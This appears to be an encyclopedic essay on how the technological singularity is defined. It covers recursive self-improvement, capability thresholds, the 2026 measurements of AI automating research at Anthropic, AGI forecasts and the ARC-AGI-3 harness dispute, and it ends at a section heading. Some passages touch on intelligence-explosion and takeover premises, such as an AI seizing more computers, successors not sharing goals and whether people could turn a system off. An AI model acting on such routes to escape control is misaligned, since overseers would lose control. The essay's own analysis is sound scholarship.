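In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word. In a loose sense, ever faster change has unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. He places the core sense between these two, as an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not the machines also get faster or anything becomes infinite.

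Chalmers uses *AI* for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is superintelligence, which he puts at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
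4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a singularity in his sense could take decades.

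The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained on the IEET website that Chalmers consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but the definitions still assume a scale for comparing a mouse, a person and a machine.

The recursion is in the third premise. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ, and that each later machine creates one more intelligent than itself by at least δ. If δ is a fixed ratio, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. If δ is 10 per cent and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. That would take about four years at one month per generation, or 49 years at one year per generation.

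All this depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption and describes how it might fail. A gain of 10 per cent might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many generations followed.

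The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking steps like this reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his argument excludes shrinking steps, because he had stipulated that each is at least δ. This is correct, but the doubt then applies to the premise that every machine can take a step that large.

### Getting better at getting better

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, asks for more than a series of improvements. A recursively self-improving system has to get "better at getting better", and its improvements should become more substantial with time. He separates this from two lesser abilities:

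- *Self-modification* changes a program's code without making it work better. Some computer viruses do this to avoid detection.
- *Self-improvement* makes a program work better at its task, but the gains soon shrink and the basic method stays the same.

Yampolskiy's example of shrinking gains is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that runs faster. To take illustrative numbers, applying the compiler to its own source code might make it 20 per cent faster. Applying the new version to the source code again might gain another 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds the gain would be zero. The faster compiler still follows the same rules for optimizing code, so it finds little that the slower one missed. The compiler therefore fails his test even though it improves itself more than once.

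It isn't clear what would count as passing the test. Suppose a system's ability goes from 100 to 110 to 121. The second gain is larger in absolute terms (11 instead of 10), but both gains are 10 per cent. Yampolskiy admits that researchers would have to decide which measure they mean. Chalmers's argument requires only that the percentage gain stay constant.

Yampolskiy also discusses a definition by the researcher Matt Mahoney that doesn't require the gains to grow. Mahoney imagines an endless series of programs, each of which writes the next and does better than the one before at a fixed goal. The series would still qualify if the improvements kept getting smaller. He also proved that the *algorithmic complexity* of the nth program, the length of the shortest description that produces it, grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because "start with the first program and run the process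 n times" is a complete description, and writing down n takes about log n digits, or about 20 bits when n is a million.

Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. That seems too strong, because a short description can specify something that is very hard to compute. For example, "search every possible continuation and choose the best" describes perfect chess in one line, but no computer can carry it out.

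*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives the most recent of these definitions. It treats the singularity as a hypothesized end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the mechanism that drives the process. The paper adopts Yampolskiy's three levels but renames his weak *self-improvement* "weak RSI". On its account, virtually all of today's AI models and agents have weak RSI, while no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. Yampolskiy would call only the strong kind recursive, so readers comparing the two papers could mistake the change of label for the arrival of RSI between 2015 and 2026.

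Zhang and colleagues count self-improvement as strong once the mechanism of improvement has itself improved. This differs from testing whether gains are growing. If a laboratory's research methods became twice as good while new ideas became three times as hard to find, the mechanism would have improved, but progress would slow to two-thirds of its old rate.

### What counts as "self"

Yampolskiy pointed out that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is unclear, because a system that keeps improving might end up replacing most of its code. He suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement", in which a program tries to create a different program that is better at achieving the same goals. This definition suits hand-written programs better than today's language models, because most of a language model's ability is in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhang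 and colleagues instead distinguish systems by whether they change their own prompts, their stored memories and skills, their weights, or the code that surrounds the model.

Chalmers's machines don't improve themselves in a strict sense either, since each builds a more intelligent successor without becoming more intelligent itself. This distinction matters for whether the successor will share its creator's goals, but not for how quickly ability grows from one generation to the next. A definition that excluded successors would also exclude Good's original argument.

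Once "self" includes a line of successors, deciding what else to include is hard. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, still relies on benchmarks and evaluation criteria that people designed. If judging an improvement is part of improving, then people are part of the system that improves itself. Zhang and colleagues report that most AI systems left to improve themselves soon stop making progress, and that language models often make their answers worse when they revise them without outside feedback.

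Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that fully autonomous self-improvement requires *introspection*, a system's ability to simulate its own workings and decide what to change. They draw on von Neumann's work on machines that build machines. He thought that machines below a critical size each build a simpler one, but that above that size the process can become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues grant that their mathematics alone doesn't show that current models fall short of introspection. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had earlier raised a related objection, that designing a mind above human level would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce one without it. A laboratory of models and people could likewise improve its next model even if none of them understood the whole system.

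A laboratory is a more natural unit of self-improvement for current AI, but counting laboratories makes the definition much easier to meet. Yampolskiy considers human computer scientists who use ever better software to build ever better AI. He says this isn't really self-improvement, because the scientists themselves don't improve, and classifies it as "indirect" recursive improvement. The AI writer J. Storrs Hall suggested that an AI would do better to earn money and buy hardware or software than to compete with a company like Intel at making them. Such an AI would become more capable through its own efforts, but buying more memory of the same type wouldn't meet Yampolskiy's definition, which would require the AI to engineer a faster type.

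In the broadest definition of recursive self-improvement, the "self" can be a whole economy. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI*, a post about terminology, uses the term for any improvement that compounds. Language and technology have been compounding in this way for a very long time, so the definition can't identify a future event. The post therefore recommends dropping the word "singularity".

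| Case | What improves | What happens in later rounds | When it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler applied to its own code | The program itself | Gains of 20%, then 3%, then nothing | If a second round is enough |
| Computers that help to design chips | An industry, including its engineers | Decades of steady progress | If "self" can be an industry |
| AI-written code under human direction | A laboratory, including its staff | Faster progress so far, with an uncertain future | If "self" can be a laboratory |
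| An AI that designs and trains its successor alone | A line of models | Nobody has built one | If a successor counts as "self" |

Chip design is a useful comparison because chips have long been used to design better chips, and nobody calls the result a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. If the feedback were strong enough to sustain itself, constant effort would have been enough.

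### Improvement at what

An improvement in one ability can come with a loss in another. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. A system trying to become more intelligent would face the same difficulty. It would also have to test for levels of intelligence above its own, which nobody knows how to do.

Chalmers shows that the argument does not need a single measure of intelligence. It needs a capacity G that amplifies itself, so that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. His example is programming ability. It also needs some capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, then both G and H will explode unless something prevents it. Whether a particular H rises with G is a separate question. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for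 the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that the connection is weak for most valuable abilities. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He thinks that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that the data needed to practise most jobs doesn't exist. The internet is full of working computer code, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A data centre full of automated researchers could keep raising its test scores without getting better at running a company or curing Alzheimer's disease. As a small example, he says that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding benchmark.

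Chalmers had anticipated part of this. G doesn't have to rise with H directly, so long as it rises with the ability to *create* systems that have H. Automated researchers who knew nothing about medicine might still design an AI that learned medicine quickly. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. His objection is strongest for work whose success can be measured only in the outside world, such as choosing which drone design would most help an army, but weak for AI research itself, where many experiments can be run and evaluated on computers.

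If Reed is right, AI could meet a strict definition of recursive self-improvement yet change little outside the laboratory for years. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing "narrow" abilities from the "broad" ones that most economic work requires.

Whether the gains are growing depends on the scale. If a system's ability goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, each gain is ten times the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same abilities are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains are equal. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that roughly agree with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. That is reasonable for comparing a mouse with a person, but the ordinary meaning gives little help in comparing two versions of a language model.

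### True by definition

If "singularity" means recursive self-improvement, the claim that recursive self-improvement will cause the singularity is true by definition. No event could refute it, so it gives us no reason to expect anything. In 1966 Marvin Minsky wrote that once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", a rapid evolutionary process would begin. If a compiler makes itself 24 per cent faster and then stops improving, it is not a counterexample if Minsky can reply that its capacity wasn't genuine. His claim is informative only if somebody can describe the capacity without mentioning how fast it works.

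A definition can also make self-improvement impossible. Yampolskiy sketches a proof in which a program can't solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves the problem. He argues that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along and hasn't improved. This treats everything a system might ever manage to do as something it can do already, which would also imply that nobody has ever learned anything.

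The definition also doesn't determine speed. Suppose a system's ability grows by 1 per cent in its first year, and the growth rate itself rises by a tenth every year, to 1.1 per cent, then 1.21 per cent. The system is getting better at getting better on any reading, but it would take 22 years to double its ability, and people would have plenty of time to study it and turn it off. Another system could meet the same definition and double its ability in a weekend. The definition also leaves open whether the resulting machines would be friendly, and whether one machine or a thousand firms would own the result.

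Chalmers avoids this circularity by requiring more than a self-improvement loop. In his reply he defines a singularity as a *rapid* increase to *superintelligence*, in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. Self-improvement might therefore fail to produce a singularity, because the loop could run slowly or stop before reaching superintelligence. His exchange with Hanson shows why speed matters. Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, since IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and cultures develop, so people would eventually reach superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that 300 years at that rate would add 90 points, which is enough for AI+ but far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

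A drawback of Chalmers's definition is that it requires recursive self-improvement. If human engineers built a superintelligence directly, and it never designed a successor, no singularity would have happened. Chalmers accepts this. He says that most of the science fiction one commentator had discussed is about greater-than-human intelligence, which "falls short of a full singularity".

The division Zhang and colleagues propose also removes the circularity, since a mechanism can fail to reach an end state. But the end state then needs a separate description, which can't be based on self-improvement.

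### AI research by AI in 2026

In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement purely theoretical. By 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work of building AI systems, and people could apply the definition to real figures.

Most of those figures come from Anthropic. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research and development is carried out by its AI model, Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. No area measured had reached AL5.

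Anthropic made these ratings itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the work Claude leads had previously taken 26 per cent of the total time, and Claude now did it instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest of the work, but people can hold that work up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

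Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect real automation either. The measures they propose include the capital share of spending on AI research. That share should rise if computers replace researchers, but it would also rise if a laboratory bought more chips for the same staff.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research changed during the autumn. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

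METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, was the outside evaluator that read the private version. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty.

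If progress doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR's central figures are therefore still compatible with Anthropic's "not yet". However, METR thought the public report in August understated the acceleration. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra judged that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

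The size of the speed-up is less certain than the headline suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The case for acceleration is much stronger with Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast.

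Even a clear doubling wouldn't show that the process sustains itself. Suppose AI assistants make a laboratory twice as productive and then stop getting more useful to it. Progress would continue at twice the old speed without accelerating further. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it inconsistently. They ask instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress while outside inputs such as human labour and training compute stay fixed. METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing *faster*, which is a weaker condition than holding it fixed.

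In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback "not currently strong enough", because each index point raised research productivity by about 9 per cent and 15 per cent was needed. METR later reported that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would meet the 15 per cent condition only if the models had gained fewer than about five points on the index between the two polls. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff gave quick answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

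### Disagreements about the word

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement had been the main driver of recent advances, and defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Five days later, in the post that introduced its index, Anthropic said it had not reached recursive self-improvement. The statements are consistent because Amodei and Anthropic defined the term differently. In a June essay, which 53AI reprints with a Chinese translation, Anthropic had reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

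| What "recursive self-improvement" requires | Who uses it | Had it happened by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement that compounds | *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI* | Yes, since long before computers |
| AI that increasingly helps to build the next AI | Amodei | Yes |
| An AI that develops its successor fully autonomously | Anthropic, in June | No |
| An improvement in the mechanism of improvement | Zhang and colleagues, for the strong kind | Not convincingly, in any deployed system |

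"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for abilities that become infinite in a finite time, while Chalmers's core sense explicitly doesn't require infinity. A rise from human level to superintelligence in two years, followed by a plateau, would therefore be an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense but not in Cunningham and colleagues'.

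Full autonomy is a poor test of whether progress is accelerating. An AI could develop its successor alone but more slowly than a team of people with good tools. A laboratory where people still approved every training run could also progress ten times as fast as before. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* describes a case like this as one of Anthropic's three scenarios, in which humans keep control of the direction and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this path, and treats "full" recursive self-improvement as a separate scenario. Either scenario could produce very rapid change, but a definition that requires full autonomy would count only the second as a singularity.

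Some disagreements don't depend on how the terms are defined. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and sees no clear bottleneck. METR also found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in the conclusion. It reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might soon change. Reed would expect much of the measured progress to be in tasks that are easy to check, and METR agrees that its index may overstate real improvement for that reason.

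The most direct evidence of a self-sustaining loop would come from a laboratory that kept its staff and computing power constant for a year or two and still produced new models at shorter intervals or with larger improvements each time. No leading laboratory has had a commercial reason to run this experiment.

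## Defining the singularity by a capability threshold

In the threshold sense, the singularity is the moment when AI reaches a stated level of ability, whether it improved itself or people did all the work. Nobody has to settle whether a laboratory counts as a "self". But somebody still has to choose the level, and the main candidates are far apart:

- An AI matches a typical human. This is the level of Chalmers's *AI*.
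- An AI exceeds every human. Chalmers's *AI+* does this, and Good's ultraintelligent machine has to do it by a wide margin.
- An AI exceeds humanity as a whole. People working together can do things that none of them could do alone, so an AI could outdo each person separately and still fall short of all of them together.
- An AI can automate AI research. It might manage this and still be a poor lawyer.

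*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defines a *weak singularity* as the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a *strong singularity* as machine intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time. Kendiukhov points out that a weak singularity has no clear date even if everyone agrees how fast machines are improving, because the date also depends on how far machine intelligence is below human intelligence now.

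His illustration uses computing speed as a rough stand-in for intelligence. He assumes that speed doubles every 18 months, starts from a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, and uses 10¹⁹, the median of published estimates, for the brain. The weak singularity is then ten years away. But the estimates range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵. The highest puts it forty years away, and the lowest puts it about 17 years in the past.

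### What a threshold leaves open

The choice of tasks can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts defines *high-level machine intelligence* as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines *full automation of labour* as the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two thresholds should be reached at about the same time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Many of them must have imagined something different when they read about jobs instead of tasks.

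Many recent thresholds are called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which roughly means an AI with as wide a range of abilities as a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding version, which requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour.

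A footnote to the same article describes the level as outperforming the *top* human on the *vast majority* of non-physical work tasks. An AI at the 95th percentile in every occupation would meet the main text's definition but not the footnote's. An AI that beat the best person in 198 of 200 occupations, but was very bad at the other two, would probably meet only the footnote's definition.

Any threshold also needs a standard of reliability. If a job has twenty steps and an AI gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, the figure is 82 per cent.

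Whether an AI crosses the threshold also depends on how much time the test allows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* cites evidence that AI can beat human experts at some AI research tasks in two-hour tests, but the experts might still win over a month. If speed counts as ability, an ordinary mind run fast enough would cross the threshold, though only with what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

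The difference in cost probably matters less. High-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than human workers, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute allows AI to cost up to five times as much as they do. Running costs would fall fivefold in about nine months even at the slowest rate that Chan and colleagues cite, which is ninefold a year.

Some thresholds use a customer's choice instead of a list of tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an *Automated Coder* as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is easy to understand but weaker than it sounds. Suppose the engineers alone could produce 100 units of software, the AI alone 120, and both together 300. If it had to choose, the company would keep the AI, but firing the engineers would still reduce its output by 60 per cent.

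Systems that are far better than people in some fields and worse in others are the hardest to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with another person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They picked the AI 73 per cent of the time. Yet leading language models were miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Averaging scores over many tests would hide a weakness like this, while requiring human-level performance on every test would let one trivial failure outweigh everything else.

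*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) defines the singularity as the arrival of an AGI that surpasses human intelligence. It divides intelligence into nine abilities, such as learning, creativity and initiative. Each ability starts with a probability of 50 per cent, which the paper raises for milestones such as a computer's victory over a champion at Go. The nine final figures average 83 per cent, which the paper takes as the probability of achieving AGI. But an AGI would need all nine abilities, and three of them are still at 50 or 60 per cent. If the nine were independent, the chance of achieving them all would be about 14 per cent. Neither number is a reliable forecast, because Lara and colleagues assigned the probabilities by hand.

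In a 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed using optimization power divided by resources used as a single measure for every field. An agent's optimization power is its ability to bring about outcomes it prefers across many kinds of situations. It can be measured in bits. If only one possible outcome in a million is as good as the one the agent achieves, the agent has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

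Dividing by resources prevents a system from counting as intelligent merely because it tried every possibility on an enormous computer, but it can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a person achieves 20 bits with a brain that uses 20 watts, and a computer achieves 40 bits with 20,000 watts. The computer has found an outcome in the best trillionth of all possible outcomes, yet by this measure it is 500 times less intelligent than the person. That ranking may be right for comparing designs, but it is strange for judging whether machines have overtaken people, since the computer achieves its goal more reliably.

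The answer also depends on which resource one counts. A computer that uses more energy than a human might need less time or fewer examples. Money is an especially awkward measure, because a rich person can achieve more than a poor one without being any cleverer. A fair comparison has to give the computer and the human the same options to choose from.

### Forecasts for different levels

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks about two levels of AI. For *weakly general AI*, a single system has to:

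- pass a Turing test, in which it convinces judges that it is human;
- score at least 90 per cent on a set of questions about ambiguous sentences;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called this level AGI and described all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person.

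For the *first general AI system*, the tasks only have to be possible for at least some humans. They include a two-hour Turing test using text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify the machine.

| Level | Who answered | When | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus users | October 2026 | September 2027 | None |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 Metaculus users | October 2026 | November 2030 | None |
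| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
| The same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 | The same |

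Differences in definition explain only part of this spread, because the groups of respondents differ too. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. All three groups answered the same precise question in the same three weeks, so the nine-year difference between superforecasters and the public comes from the respondents alone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that about half of the variation in this panel's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

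The date of a survey matters because opinions have been changing quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and in October 2025 their median answer was 17 October 2027. Over the next year, that date moved only six weeks earlier, while the date for the first general AI system moved from June 2033 to November 2030. The researchers would therefore probably give an earlier date than 2047 if they were surveyed again now. The institute's panel finished answering in May 2026, four months before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model.

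The institute's dates look earlier than they are because they assume that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance and, if it happens, puts the chance by 2050 at 50 per cent and by 2065 at 75 per cent. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. An overall chance of 50 per cent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent, which the median expert's figures place at about 2057. The panel might also take a few years to agree about a system that already existed.

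The forecast date also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the forecasting site Manifold, copies the Metaculus question and has an expected date of 2036. That date is a mean, and a few guesses near 2100 can move a mean years later while barely changing a median.

The best evidence of how definitions affect forecasts comes from comparing one group's answers at one time. Metaculus users put three years between their two levels, while AI researchers put 69 years between theirs. The 20-year gap between the Metaculus date for general AI and the institute's date for AGI reflects differences in definitions, respondents and timing, and these figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

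A precise threshold can also make the date depend on something trivial. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an earlier forecast of weakly general AI by January 2026. That February, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed business professor Ethan Mollick's claim that AI had met every condition except the Atari game. Mollick credited three different models with the other three conditions, but the question requires a single system to meet all four. A newer model could probably meet those three, so the official date may depend mostly on when someone gets a general-purpose model to explore 24 rooms of the 1980s Atari game.

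### One model, two scores

A numerical threshold seems to avoid these difficulties only if the test is fixed. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out by exploring how each game behaves and what counts as winning. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. If someone had set the threshold for AGI at 90 per cent beforehand, Astra would have reached it only in the second set-up.

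The two set-ups used different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard one.

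OpenAI had been arguing for this kind of harness since July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A human player remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems reasonable to let a model do the same. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and that comparing companies requires identical conditions. Both positions are defensible, but anyone using the score as a threshold has to choose between them before seeing the results.

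According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9 per cent score. Many reports compare that score with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol was tested with the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. So if any harness is allowed, Astra was not the only model to pass.

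Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". His organisation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* nonetheless quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model the best they had ever tested.

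The comparison with humans also depends on the test. By Muehlhauser and Salamon's measure, Astra is more intelligent than people if the resource is actions, but far less intelligent if it is money. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. It excludes anyone who gave up, so it is harder to beat than a typical participant. However, Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts at a game.

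Some people think AI passed the threshold before Astra existed. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes a commentary in *Nature* in which four of the university's academics argue that AGI already exists. They start from Turing's conversation test, which is much easier to pass than the institute's requirement of outperforming strong professionals in every desk job. Many of the experts who answered 2050 could accept everything the four academics say about today's systems without changing their answer.

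### What happens after the threshold

An advantage of a capability threshold is that people can check whether an AI has reached it. Checking whether AI has started to improve itself rapidly requires years of data and a judgement about causes, whereas anyone with access to Astra can run it on a fixed test and get a score. A threshold definition also doesn't depend on how AI reaches the threshold. Kendiukhov notes that machine intelligence could exceed human intelligence after growing only linearly, or even more slowly. The definition therefore covers the case that Chalmers excludes, in which people build a superintelligence directly and it never designs a successor.

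The main objection is that we can't predict what happens next just from an AI reaching a certain level. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of an AI whose effective intelligence matches that of all the world's AI researchers combined. On its own, such an AI would make progress at the same rate as those researchers, and could take decades to double its intelligence. Predicting an explosion requires another premise, such as that the AI can take over many more computers or that each improvement makes the next one easier.

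Experts disagree about such premises even when they agree on the capability level. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median AI researcher saw an "about even chance" that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The same survey's median estimate was a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Superintelligence could therefore come decades after the threshold.

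Automation of AI research is the capability threshold most closely linked to its consequences, because that research produces better AI. But METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports that some people expect the resulting acceleration to transform the economy, while others are sceptical. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to find where they disagreed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement to a lack of strong evidence.

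Forecasts of what follows AGI are also hard to reconcile with one another. Metaculus users expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to their date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before they expect the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, but the order is still puzzling. A smaller group of 35 expects the world economy to be growing by about 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI. At that rate it would double in just under ten years, while Hanson's economy of emulations doubles in months.

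## Defining the singularity by growth, infinity or unpredictability

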